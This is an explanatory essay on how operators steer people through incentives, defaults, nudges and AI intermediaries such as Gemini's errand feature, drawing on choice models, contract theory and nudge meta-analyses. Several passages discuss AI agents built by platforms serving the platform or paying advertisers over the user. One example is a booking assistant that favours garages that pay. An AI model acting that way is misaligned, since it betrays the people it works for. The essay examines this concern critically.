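# Shaping human behaviour through incentives and AI intermediaries

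## What does it mean to shape behaviour through incentives?

An incentive is anything that changes what a person gains or loses by an action, in money, time, effort or standing. Steering means deliberately changing a person's situation or information so that they more often do what somebody else wants. Without giving orders, a city can steer drivers towards the bus by raising parking charges, and a shop can steer shoppers towards its own brand by putting it at eye level. Much steering now happens through software, because people use it to search, shop, travel and plan their days, and whoever sets its aims can make one action easier than the rest.

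Google's Gemini assistant is a small example. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced on 17 November that Tasks, the feature Gemini uses to run errands, was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes one errand, in which Woodward, a Google vice president whose responsibilities include the app, asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service for the family's 2019 Honda. Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar, all in under five minutes.

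Gemini did the waiting and compared diaries for Woodward, which made booking the easiest thing to do about the car, even though nobody had urged Woodward to have it serviced. Only the two garages that Google Maps returned as nearest could get the job, and Woodward may never have considered which garage to use. Ordering rides and groceries works in much the same way. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini prepares the order and the person only confirms it. If the person never does, the items may stay in the cart, one step from purchase.

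Many people have access to such an assistant. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's figure of more than a billion monthly users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier. Far fewer could have been handing over errands then, because Tasks was open only to paying subscribers until the November launch, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026). *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a mostly admiring commentary on the new assistants, adds that most people still have no idea what to do with them.

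Three roles recur in all of this. Gemini is an intermediary: software that stands between a person and the options open to them, and selects, ranks, books, buys or advises. Google is the operator, meaning the firm, state or person that sets the intermediary's aims. Woodward is the user, the person on whose behalf, or in front of whom, the intermediary works. (Here the user happens to work for the operator. Ordinarily they are strangers.)

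The operator's aims may differ from the user's. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) examines software whose success depends on the user doing something, such as clicking, buying or exercising. If the user also wants to do it, the software and the user cooperate, and to the extent that the user doesn't, they compete. This mismatch is easy to overlook. A recommender system, for example, predicts how a person will react to each item and orders the items accordingly. The reaction it measures is usually a click, but engineers often describe the system as maximising relevance to the user.

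### Four ways to change what someone does

Burr and colleagues start from the textbook account of a decision. A person has a set of available actions. For each action *a* the person holds beliefs about which results *s* may follow, written P(s | a), and puts a value on each result, U(a, s). The person then takes the action with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over the possible results s.

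Anyone who wants a different action to come out of this calculation has to alter something that goes in. That leaves four places to work, and the garage booking can illustrate each of them, with invented details:

- **Options.** The operator leaves a garage out of the search, so the user cannot pick it.
- **Payoffs and costs.** A garage takes $20 off for bookings made through the assistant, or the assistant does the phoning for one garage and leaves the user to phone the other.
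- **Beliefs.** The assistant reports that one garage has poor reviews. The report may be true or false, and Burr and colleagues call the false kind deception.
- **Tastes.** After some years of delegating, the user comes to find any phone call to a business unbearable.

Payoffs and tastes both enter the formula through U, but a changed taste stays with the person, unlike a discount, which stops working when the garage withdraws it.

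Nearly two decades earlier, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had proposed a related classification from the regulator's perspective. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), which builds on a 1998 article of his, names four things that regulate behaviour. Law threatens punishment. Social norms do too, but a community can punish without the government. The market regulates through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including what others have built. For example, a highway and a railway line between two neighbourhoods keep residents apart without any rule. Online, code takes the place of architecture, as when a site requires a password and shuts out everyone without one.

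Lessig argued that governments could regulate the internet, though many people at the time held that its nature made this impossible. He said that the internet has no nature, because its code is a design that its writers can change and that governments can press them to change. An assistant's search for garages is also a design, so its developers can change it and governments can press them to do so.

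Most commands leave people's options in place. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour doesn't stop a car from doing 70, but it adds the prospect of a fine. A command backed by punishment therefore works mainly by changing payoffs, as a payment does, except that it adds a penalty instead of a reward. Removing the option itself takes architecture, such as a speed limiter in the engine. Messages work by changing beliefs.

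Opinions differ on when software coerces people. Burr and colleagues count a promotional video that viewers cannot skip as mild coercion, since it restricts what the viewer can do. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* limits the term to cases where someone removes a person's *meaningful* options or makes an offer the person cannot refuse, so a song recommendation on Spotify does not qualify. On that narrower definition, the video takes up viewers' time but does not coerce them, provided they can go elsewhere. The narrower definition seems more useful for consumer software, but applying it depends heavily on whether users have a real alternative. In a German case against Facebook that Burr and colleagues mention, competition regulators considered whether users were free to reject its terms or whether fear of social isolation left them no real choice.

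Nudges are harder to classify. The term comes from the 2008 book *Nudge* by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options or their prices. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes options. The best-known kind of nudge is the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Burr and colleagues explain that nudges work because people with limited time and attention rely on mental shortcuts, such as going by what stands out or what others do.

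The fruit changes what the diner notices, which is close to changing beliefs. A default also changes friction, the time and effort an action requires apart from its price, because one option now takes no clicks and the others take a few. Since acting uses up a person's effort, a default is an incentive as well as a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein distinguished nudges from incentives by requiring that a nudge be easy to avoid. By that test, a pre-ticked box is a nudge, but a subscription that takes an hour on the phone to cancel is not, even though its price hasn't changed. Researchers disagree about how far nudges move people on average.

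### A model of a single choice

Lessig described the "net regulation" of an action as the sum of the four effects, without giving the sum any units. Economists have a standard model that does. Let D be the advantage of an action over its alternative, with money, time, effort and standing all converted into one scale. The chance that a person picks the action is then

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

When D = 0, the options are equal and the chance is 50%. The chance rises towards 100% as D increases and falls towards 0% as D becomes more negative.

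The chance is never 0 or 100% because an observer sees only part of what an option is worth to someone. Mood, weather and private taste make up the rest, which the model treats as random. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter that teaches the model with travel choices, states that this random part follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and is independent across options and people. These assumptions give the random part of each option's value a standard deviation of about 1.28 units in the formula above, so a one-unit difference is substantial but not overwhelming.

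Suppose a train journey is worth 1 unit less to a traveller than driving. Then D = −1, and the traveller takes the train 27% of the time. If an assistant books the seat in advance, loads the ticket onto the phone and puts the departure in the calendar, it saves the traveller 1.5 units of effort. D rises to 0.5, and the traveller takes the train 62% of the time, an increase of 35 percentage points. The fare, the timetable and the traveller's opinion of trains have not changed.

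The same help does much less for someone whose mind is nearly made up. TFResource gives the example of a choice between driving alone, sharing a ride and taking public transport. As the value of driving alone rises in steps of 1.5 units, its share goes from 6% to 21%, then 55%, 84% and 96%. The step from 21% to 55% adds over 30 points, while the last step adds 12. An operator with a limited budget for making an option easier will therefore change the most choices by spending it on people who are close to undecided.

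Only differences between options affect the choice. If the assistant made driving and the train easier by the same amount, nobody would switch between them, so to steer people it has to help one option more than the other. The model also covers hiding an option. In another of TFResource's examples, driving alone has 69% of trips, sharing a ride 25% and public transport 6%. If ride-sharing is taken off the screen, the formula gives driving alone 92% and public transport 8%, because the model keeps the ratio between the remaining options fixed. That is a strong assumption, since people who wanted to share a ride may well not have a car.

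The model has passed at least one hard test, which Daniel McFadden, the economist who developed it, describes in Access Magazine. In 1973 the official forecast was that BART, an electric railway then under construction in the San Francisco area, would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted the model to their circumstances and forecast 6.3%. In 1975, after the railway opened, the share was 6.2%. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would use the bus once the railway was there, and presumably these errors partly offset each other. The result supports using the model to predict shares of a population more than it supports using it to predict what any one traveller will do.

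### Best now and best over time

An action is locally optimal if it is best for the person at the moment of choice, given their options, costs and information. Of every 100 travellers, 62 take the train after the assistant has booked it, and for them the train is locally optimal. Thirty-five of those 62 would otherwise have driven. They have not made a mistake or given in to anyone, and the operator has fuller trains.

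The phrase "in front of them" matters in this definition because people can overlook some of the costs of a choice. McFadden observes that people respond more to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the car's loss of value, and connects this with how they weigh immediate against delayed gratification. For the traveller without an assistant, driving leads the train by 1 unit. If each drive also wears out the car by 1.2 units that the driver doesn't consider at the time, driving is still locally optimal every morning, but it leaves the driver 0.2 units worse off per trip than the train would, or 20 units over a hundred trips. An assistant that books the train helps this person, but one that has a taxi waiting at the door each morning could use the same 1.5 units of saved effort to build an expensive habit, even though each ride seems sensible on its own.

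Some users ask for help with this problem. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* lists rebuilding a person's calendar to help them form habits towards their goals as one of the things Gemini can do. A user who asks for this wants to make it easier next week to act on what they want over a year. Burr and colleagues see a similar use for nudges when a person's own goals conflict, and give fitness devices as an example.

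Long use can also change the user. Burr and colleagues describe how repeated exposure to certain content may shift someone's beliefs about what most people think, and how a repeatedly rewarding stimulus may produce behavioural addiction, which they treat as a change in the person's values. The operator may not have intended these changes, but they make "best over time" harder to define, because the user judging the outcome no longer has the tastes they had when they made the first choice.

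The rules of thumb people pick up give them some protection against all this. McFadden illustrates this with a sketch map of the Bordeaux wine country, on which an optical illusion makes Saint-Émilion look closer to the city than Margaux, although the distances are equal. He doubts that it misleads many wine lovers, because travellers learn to distrust the look of a map and add up the distances. This habit protects people only if they still read the map themselves.

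### What kind of intermediary

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect people to do less of this checking as AI agents (systems built on language models that carry out tasks for a user) take over everyday transactions. They describe intermediaries along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

One dimension is whether the intermediary is a representative or a go-between. A representative acts for one party, as a lawyer should, while a go-between moves back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does. Another is whether the intermediary advances the interests of the party it works for, its own interests, or those of a third party. A representative may not advance its client's interests, since a lawyer in the pay of the other side is still formally a representative. The remaining dimension is how far the intermediary determines what is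 possible between the parties. A neutral intermediary carries whatever people put into it. At the other end, eBay identifies and prohibits attempts by its users to swap contact details, which rules out a kind of deal that buyer and seller might both prefer.

Kapoor and colleagues place today's large platforms at the unfavourable end of all three, as intermediaries that serve themselves and largely set the terms on which others meet. They expect agents built by these companies to do the same by default, and propose agents that users control as the alternative.

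The garage call fits that description only partly. Gemini acted much like a representative, in that it spoke only for Woodward and told the dealerships right away that it was an AI. It had a good deal of influence over what was possible, since Google's own map supplied the candidates and the user saw a finished booking. Whose interests it served is the least settled of the three questions. The call saved Woodward time, and Google may have gained nothing from the choice of garage. But Rijo reports that agents are coming to Google's search engine next, with monetization to follow. Once garages can pay to be the one that gets the call, the easiest booking for the user may also be the one that earns Google the most.

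## How can someone make the action they want another person's best choice?

To change a person's choice, a payment must exceed the gap between what their best alternative is worth to them and what the wanted action is worth to them. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) gives the example of a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill. The tenant prefers the thermostat setting that costs the landlord the most, but will accept a lower one for a payment above the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week at 23 degrees is worth $10 to the tenant and a week at 20 degrees is worth $7, so the gap is $3. If the lower setting saves $8 of gas, the landlord can pay slightly over $3 and keep nearly $5, and 20 degrees becomes the tenant's best choice that week. The landlord has to pay again the next week because the tenant still prefers 23 degrees.

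Paying exactly the gap makes the two settings equally good. In the choice model from the previous section, the person then picks each half the time, although theorists often assume that they pick the one the operator wants. Raising the chance of that choice to 95% takes about 3 units on top of the gap, so an operator who wants to be fairly sure of one particular person's choice must overpay.

The landlord also doesn't know the gap, and asking may not help, since the tenant has a reason to exaggerate. But a tenant who thinks only about the current week reveals it by accepting and refusing offers. If they refuse $2 and accept $4, the gap is between those amounts. A low offer risks another week of full heating but may show that a smaller payment is enough. Reddi and Brunskill compute the sequence of offers that minimises the landlord's expected total cost. With a single alternative setting this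 is easy, because the landlord need only remember the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one. A tenant who thinks ahead could mislead the landlord by refusing $4 in the hope of $6.

### Hidden effort

An operator often sees only the result of someone's work, not the effort behind it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal pays, the agent (here a person, not an AI agent) does the work, and the pay can depend only on the result. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which a project is worth 1 to the operator if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

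| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 1/6 | 50% |
| Full | 1/2 | 100% |

If the operator could see effort, it would pay 1/2 for full effort and keep the other 1/2. Paying 1/2 for success instead doesn't induce full effort, because full effort would leave the worker with nothing after costs, while half effort earns 1/4 on average and costs 1/6, leaving 1/12. The payment for success must rise to 2/3 before full effort is as good for the worker as half effort. Both then leave the worker 1/6, and the operator keeps 1/3 under full effort. The gap rule still holds, but the worker's best alternative has improved, because half effort earns the same payment half the time.

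The operator can do better if the worker learns from experience. Guruganesh and colleagues consider a worker who favours whichever action would have earned the highest total over all rounds so far. The operator pays slightly over 2/3 for success during the first half of the rounds and nothing during the second. When the payments stop, the totals for half and full effort are about the same. Each unpaid round then lowers the total for full effort by 1/2 and the total for half effort by only 1/6, so the worker drops to half effort and stays there, unpaid, until the end. The operator averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than any fixed offer would bring, and the worker ends up with roughly nothing.

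In some other cases, this kind of contract leaves both sides better off than the best fixed one. The operator must know roughly when the relationship will end, and the advantage shrinks as the end date becomes less certain. The operator also gains nothing from it when the learner is more careful and checks, for each action they have been taking, whether another would have done better in its place.

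### Promises that never fall due

An operator can sometimes steer people without paying anything when their payoffs depend on one another's choices. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study an operator that can only promise payments based on what everybody does. It cannot change the rules, forbid anything or fine anyone, and it assumes only that nobody picks a dominated option. The k in the title is the most the operator will have to pay.

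In one example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow provider, such as two communication lines. A user alone on the fast line gets 6, and a user alone on the slow line gets 4. If both choose the same line, each gets half its value, or 3 on the fast line and 2 on the slow one. The operator wants them on different lines, so it promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast line, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow line.

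| First user | Second user | Payoffs without the promises | Payoffs with the promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3 and 3 | 13 and 3 |
| Fast | Slow | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Slow | Fast | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Slow | Slow | 2 and 2 | 2 and 12 |

With the promises in place, the first user does better on the fast line whatever the second user does, getting 13 instead of 4 if the second user is also there and 6 instead of 2 if not. The second user does better on the slow line, getting 4 instead of 3 if the first user is on the fast line and 12 instead of 6 if not. So the first user takes the fast line, the second takes the slow line, and the operator owes neither of the promised payments.

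The promises work like insurance. The first user's only reason to avoid the fast line was the risk of meeting the other user there and getting 3 instead of 4. The example uses promises of 10 only to make it easier to read. A promise of 1 would have covered the first user's loss, and by the same reasoning a promise of 4 would have been enough for the second user.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a general formula for the price of an outcome z:

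k(z) = Σ max [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)], summed over all users i.

U_i is user i's payoff, and the maximum runs over every action x_i the user could take while the others stick to their part of z. The operator adds up the most each user could gain by deviating alone. If the operator wanted both users on the fast line, each could gain 1 by leaving, so the price would be 2. Putting both on the slow line would cost 8. With a single user, the formula gives the landlord's gap.

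An operator can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by deviating alone. The congestion game has two equilibria. This operator's promises give the fast line to the first user, but it could have favoured the second for free too. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that private recommendations extend the result to random outcomes, so the operator could also be fair at no cost. It would toss a coin to decide who gets the fast line, tell each user privately where to go, and promise a large sum to anyone who obeys when the other doesn't. Each user would then get 5 on average.

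All this assumes that everyone takes in the promises and responds at once. If people respond instead to what others did last time, an equilibrium that costs nothing to keep may be expensive to reach. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition*, give the example of a government moving drivers from petrol to electric cars. At each step, the operator pays a person the difference between what they would gain from their best response to the current situation and what they would gain from the action it wants next. The cheapest route may pass through arrangements that nobody wants for their own sake. Huang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a free route exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable when either the number of people following the main player or the number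 of options each has is small and fixed.

### People who learn by trial

Many people learn which actions work best for them by trying things. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) models them using regret, which is how much more a person would have earned by sticking to the single best action in every round. A no-regret learner is someone whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever method they use to learn.

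No fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret learner. Suppose two people do well only if they make the same choice, and they are used to A although B would be better for both. Zhang and colleagues construct a pair who choose A in every round where doing so is still an equilibrium under the operator's payments. Each round in which the payments move them off A costs the operator more than half a unit, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A budget of 100 therefore pays for at most 200 such rounds, after which they go back to A for good. Over a long enough time, those rounds add too little regret to stop the pair from counting as no-regret learners. This is a worst case, and a real pair might well notice that B is better and keep choosing it after a short period of payments.

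If the total may grow, the average payment can still shrink to zero. In each round the operator pays everyone who takes the wanted action a small bonus, α, and adds a full unit of compensation if somebody else has failed to take theirs. Missing the target now costs a person at least α, whatever the others do. Someone whose regret after T rounds is at most R(T) can therefore miss it at most R(T)/α times. Compensation falls due only in rounds when somebody misses, so with n people the average payment is at most about

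α + n × R(T) / (α × T).

A large bonus is expensive in itself, while a small one leaves more misses to compensate for. The best compromise is a bonus near the square root of n × R(T)/T. For common learning methods, R(T) grows like the square root of T, so the average payment falls like 1/T^(1/4). Running sixteen times as many rounds therefore halves the average payment but multiplies the total by eight.

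That is slow by human standards. Two people who make a daily choice for thirty years play about 11,000 rounds. If their regret equals the square root of T, the theorem guarantees only that the average payment stays below about 55% of the payoff scale. Bringing the guarantee under 5% takes about 160 million rounds. Actual payments may be much lower. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues simulated, modest payments brought the players to the exact target, but those players were learning programs. The theory suits software that routes traffic or places bids better than it suits commuters, because such software can play millions of rounds.

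The operator in that work already knows what everyone wants. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an operator can learn these preferences. The landlord's method of trying a price and watching the response fails here, because a learner's current choice still reflects earlier payments. Instead, the operator keeps adjusting its payments to leave the learner as badly off as possible, while the learner tries to earn as much as possible. This ends when the payments cancel out the learner's preferences, making every option equally good. If the learner is indifferent when option B pays 3 more than option A, it must value A itself by 3 more than B.

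This also takes time. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the number of possible combinations of actions. Twenty people with two options each have over a million combinations. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extends the approach to games of several moves, in which the operator sees only what happened and not what people would have done otherwise. The operator can still learn their preferences and steer them while its average payment shrinks to zero, but halving the average that the proof guarantees now takes about 256 times as many rounds. The proof also requires each player to learn separately for every context the operator announces, which a program can do more easily than a person.

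### Choices in sequence

One choice often determines which choices come next. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who has little use for a video game until they own a console, so a retailer who wants to sell games may do best to discount the console. Researchers model such cases as a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. A rule that picks an action for every situation is called a policy. In policy teaching, which the computer scientists Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes began, an operator looks for incentives that get a person to adopt the policy the operator wants. In reward shaping under a budget, the operator has a fixed sum to spend and looks for the bonuses that benefit the operator most.

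*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses navigation apps as a motivating example. The operator of an app such as Waze may want drivers to try little-used roads or pass shops that have paid for advertising, and it can offer coupons to those who do. In the paper's worked example, the person's favourite path is worth 8 to them and 2 to the operator. The operator's favourite is worth 5 to the operator but only 6 to the person, so the operator would need a bonus of 2 to make it match the person's favourite. Its budget is only 1, but it can put that bonus on the last step of a third path, worth 7 to the person and 3.5 to the operator. That path then ties with the person's favourite, and if the person breaks the tie in the operator's favour, the operator gains 1.5.

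With only a handful of paths, anyone can find the answer by checking them all. The problem gets harder when there are many separate places to spend the money. Suppose a driver may reach any of 40 junctions. At each one, a bonus of a certain size would change the driver's turn, and that change is worth a certain amount to the operator. The operator must decide which junctions to pay for, and there are more than a trillion combinations. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that this is the knapsack problem, a classic NP-hard puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

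The difficulty gives users little protection, because an operator doesn't need the perfect plan. For problems shaped like a branching tree, Ben-Porat and colleagues give a fast method that does at least as well as the best plan within budget, if the operator overspends by a small percentage. Not knowing what the user wants is a bigger obstacle. According to Savas and colleagues, an operator with no budget limit can quickly compute the cheapest sequence of offers if it knows what a person wants. If it knows only that the person is one of several types, finding the sequence with the lowest worst-case cost is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The exception is when one type always demands more than the others, because the operator can then plan for that type alone.

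### Real users and real operators

These results are theorems about idealised people, and some come with tests in computer simulations. An intermediary with detailed records meets the theorems' assumptions better than a government does in some respects and worse in others.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the operator sees what everyone does. An app that makes the bookings has a record of each one, whereas a transport ministry may see ticket sales without knowing who would otherwise have driven. But the app only has records of its own users. If the second user in the congestion example uses a rival's app, the operator can't tell whether it owes the first user 10. The records also may not show effort. A fitness app records that someone opened a lesson but perhaps not whether they did the exercises, so its operator faces the principal-agent problem again and has to pay more.

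Detailed records help an operator most by revealing people's preferences. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately has one of two sets of tastes, and the operator wants a different action from each. The promised payment for the first action must be at least 7 higher than the payment for the second under one set of tastes, and at least 1 lower under the other. No single pair of payments can meet both conditions, however large the sums, but an operator who can tell the two kinds of player apart can make each a different offer. An app can do this every day using each person's history of accepted and refused offers, while a government usually has to publish one subsidy for everybody who qualifies. The app's advantage weakens once users realise that their refusals affect the next offer.

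Getting people to believe a promise is harder for an app than for a government. The operator in *K-Implementation* has no power except its reliability, and people can't see it keep a promise that never falls due. A government can write the promise into law and let people sue if it doesn't pay, although a later government may repeal the law. An app can usually change its terms much faster. It can earn trust by making small payments promptly and often, but it might gain by stopping them, as the contract that pays a worker for only half the time shows. Steering learners takes less trust because they respond to what they have already received, but the operator has to keep paying.

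The theory also assumes that people don't collude. With the promises of 10, the two users in the congestion example can both take the fast line and collect 13 and 3, a total of 16 instead of the 10 they get by splitting up. If the first gives the second 3, both are better off at the operator's expense. The smaller promises of 1 and 4 remove this incentive, because the pair can then make at most 8 by both taking the fast line. The operator must know the payoffs well to set promises that precisely, which again favours whoever has the records. The operator may also be able to use records to spot pairs who choose the same line suspiciously often. Records are less help against accidents, and Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that a system failure could leave the operator owing money it never expected to pay.

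They also assume only one operator. Suppose a rival wants the second user on the fast line and promises 10 to the second user if both choose fast and 10 to the first if both choose slow. Each user now gets 13 if both choose fast and 12 if both choose slow. If they choose different lines, the one on the fast line gets 6 and the other gets 4. The only stable outcomes are therefore the ones both operators were trying to prevent, in which the users choose the same line and each operator owes 10. A government can ban a competing offer, but an app has to outbid it or persuade its users to ignore it.

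## How strongly do people respond to nudges and to payments?

An operator can work out the price of a choice only if it knows how strongly people prefer one option to another. Field experiments measure how much people actually change their behaviour, and much of the evidence concerns nudges. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43.

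The number d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals usually differ. If households' daily electricity use has a standard deviation of 5 kilowatt-hours, d = 0.4 means an average saving of 2 kilowatt-hours a day. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, d = 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

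### The missing studies

Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result than a dull one, and journals are more likely to print it. This publication bias inflates small studies most, because when the true effect is small, a small study reaches statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from attempts to get people to do things such as recycle and save energy without paying them. The average effect was 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in larger ones. Small studies may also use more intensive methods, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

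Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern in their data and judged the bias moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues called it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They fitted many models of how studies go missing and averaged the results, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. It was 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

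The title of that paper is easy to misread, because the combined data did not settle whether the average effect of nudges is zero. The data fitted an average of exactly zero about as well as they fitted some other average. For nudges that supply information, however, the data favoured a zero average by about 34 to 1.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the recorded estimates are positive, so the models must assume that a great many failures went unpublished. The true effects might instead be lopsided, with most nudges doing almost nothing, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. The published data alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

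This is a fair objection to treating 0.04 as the effect of every nudge. Replication Index also calculates that, under the model Maier and colleagues used, the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26. That is less encouraging than it seems, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero with the same spread averages about 0.24, and an operator trying a new nudge doesn't know whether its true effect is positive.

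### Every trial, published or not

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of missing studies by using a complete record of trials from two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. One unit works with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. A typical trial compared an agency's usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan with a shorter, personalised one that set out clear steps.

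| | Published trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Typical (median) group size | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial without a significant result as one with. Without this bias, the published average would have been 3.9 points, so unpublished trials explain about two thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the published ones more often involved personal contact or a redesigned choice. The academics they surveyed expected 4 points from the nudge units' trials, while nudge practitioners expected 1.95.

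The earlier choice model can put all these results on one scale. In that model, one standard deviation of the difference between two options is about 1.8 units. The conversion is rough because the studies behind d measure outcomes as different as calories and donations.

| Estimate | Units in the choice model | Take-up that would otherwise be 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.78 | 35% |
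| DellaVigna and Linos, published trials | 0.41 | 27% |
| DellaVigna and Linos, nudge-unit trials | 0.09 | 22% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | 0.07 | 21% |

The two lowest figures nearly agree, although one comes from a statistical correction and the other from a full record. An ordinary nudge therefore seems to change the behaviour of one or two people in a hundred. That can still be worthwhile, since sending another email costs almost nothing. By this standard, the 1.5 units of saved effort in the train example would be a very large effect.

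### Why defaults hold up better

The nudge-unit average leaves out defaults because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only one of the units' 165 trials that changed a default, which was so unlike the others. Mertens and colleagues found an average of 0.62 for defaults, the highest of the nine techniques they compared, but didn't correct for publication bias. Maier and colleagues did correct for it, and found 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, for all nudges that rearrange the options, a group that includes defaults. They found 0.01 for reminders and other nudges that help people follow through. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were just as sceptical about nudges in general but named defaults as an exception.

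The likely reason is that people who ignore every message still end up with the default option. A reminder works only if the person opens it, is persuaded and then acts. If 40% open it, a quarter of those are persuaded and half of those follow through, it changes what 5% of people do. Wording has the same weakness as a reminder. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covers 89 studies of health messages about what other people do, and the messages' small average effect disappeared after correction for publication bias.

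Some of the most striking figures for defaults need careful interpretation. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which organ-donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in those that register people unless they object. But the countries also differ in other ways, and people who didn't object may simply never have thought about donation.

Defaults are also limited to outcomes that don't require the person to act. A default can enrol someone in a gym, but the person still has to exercise. Software that books and buys on people's behalf widens the range of these outcomes.

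### Payments beside nudges

In *Show Me the Money!*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a payment and a message in the same experiment. They recruited households with electric cars in Calgary, Canada, and randomly assigned them to three groups. According to NBER's *Shifting Electric Vehicle Owners to Off-Peak Charging*, one group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour charged between 10 pm and 6 am, a discount of roughly 23%. Another received a message about how off-peak charging benefits society, and the third served as a comparison.

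The payment cut charging at peak hours by 49%, while the message had no discernible effect. A driver would have earned only $1.40 for a 40-kilowatt-hour charge. If each kilowatt-hour is treated as a choice between peak and off-peak charging, the payment had an effect of at least 0.67 units in the choice model, about seven times the average effect of the nudge units' interventions.

The drivers charged off-peak only while they were paid to. When the researchers later stopped paying part of the rewarded group, those drivers went back to roughly the comparison group's charging times, while those still being paid kept charging off-peak, according to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025).

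Messages sometimes change when people charge their electric cars. *Electric Vehicle Charging at the Workplace* (Garg, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) followed 629 drivers at the University of California San Diego. Environmental messages moved some charging to later in the morning, when there is more solar power. The trial also offered discounts for charging on campus, which were the same at every hour, unlike the Calgary payments for charging at particular hours. In an earlier draft of the paper, the larger discounts moved charging away from the solar hours and into the night and early morning, partly because drivers worried about finding an available charger.

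Exercise takes more effort than setting a charging time. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports a simultaneous test of 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks, although small lasting effects are hard to detect. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best, so operators that can try many versions at once have an advantage.

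Some effects outlast the intervention. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that when companies stop sending households letters about their energy use, the savings shrink by 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, half the savings would remain after three to seven years. The review suggests that repetition forms a habit. Households may also have made changes that need no further effort, such as fitting more efficient bulbs, whereas a driver can reset a charging timer in seconds.

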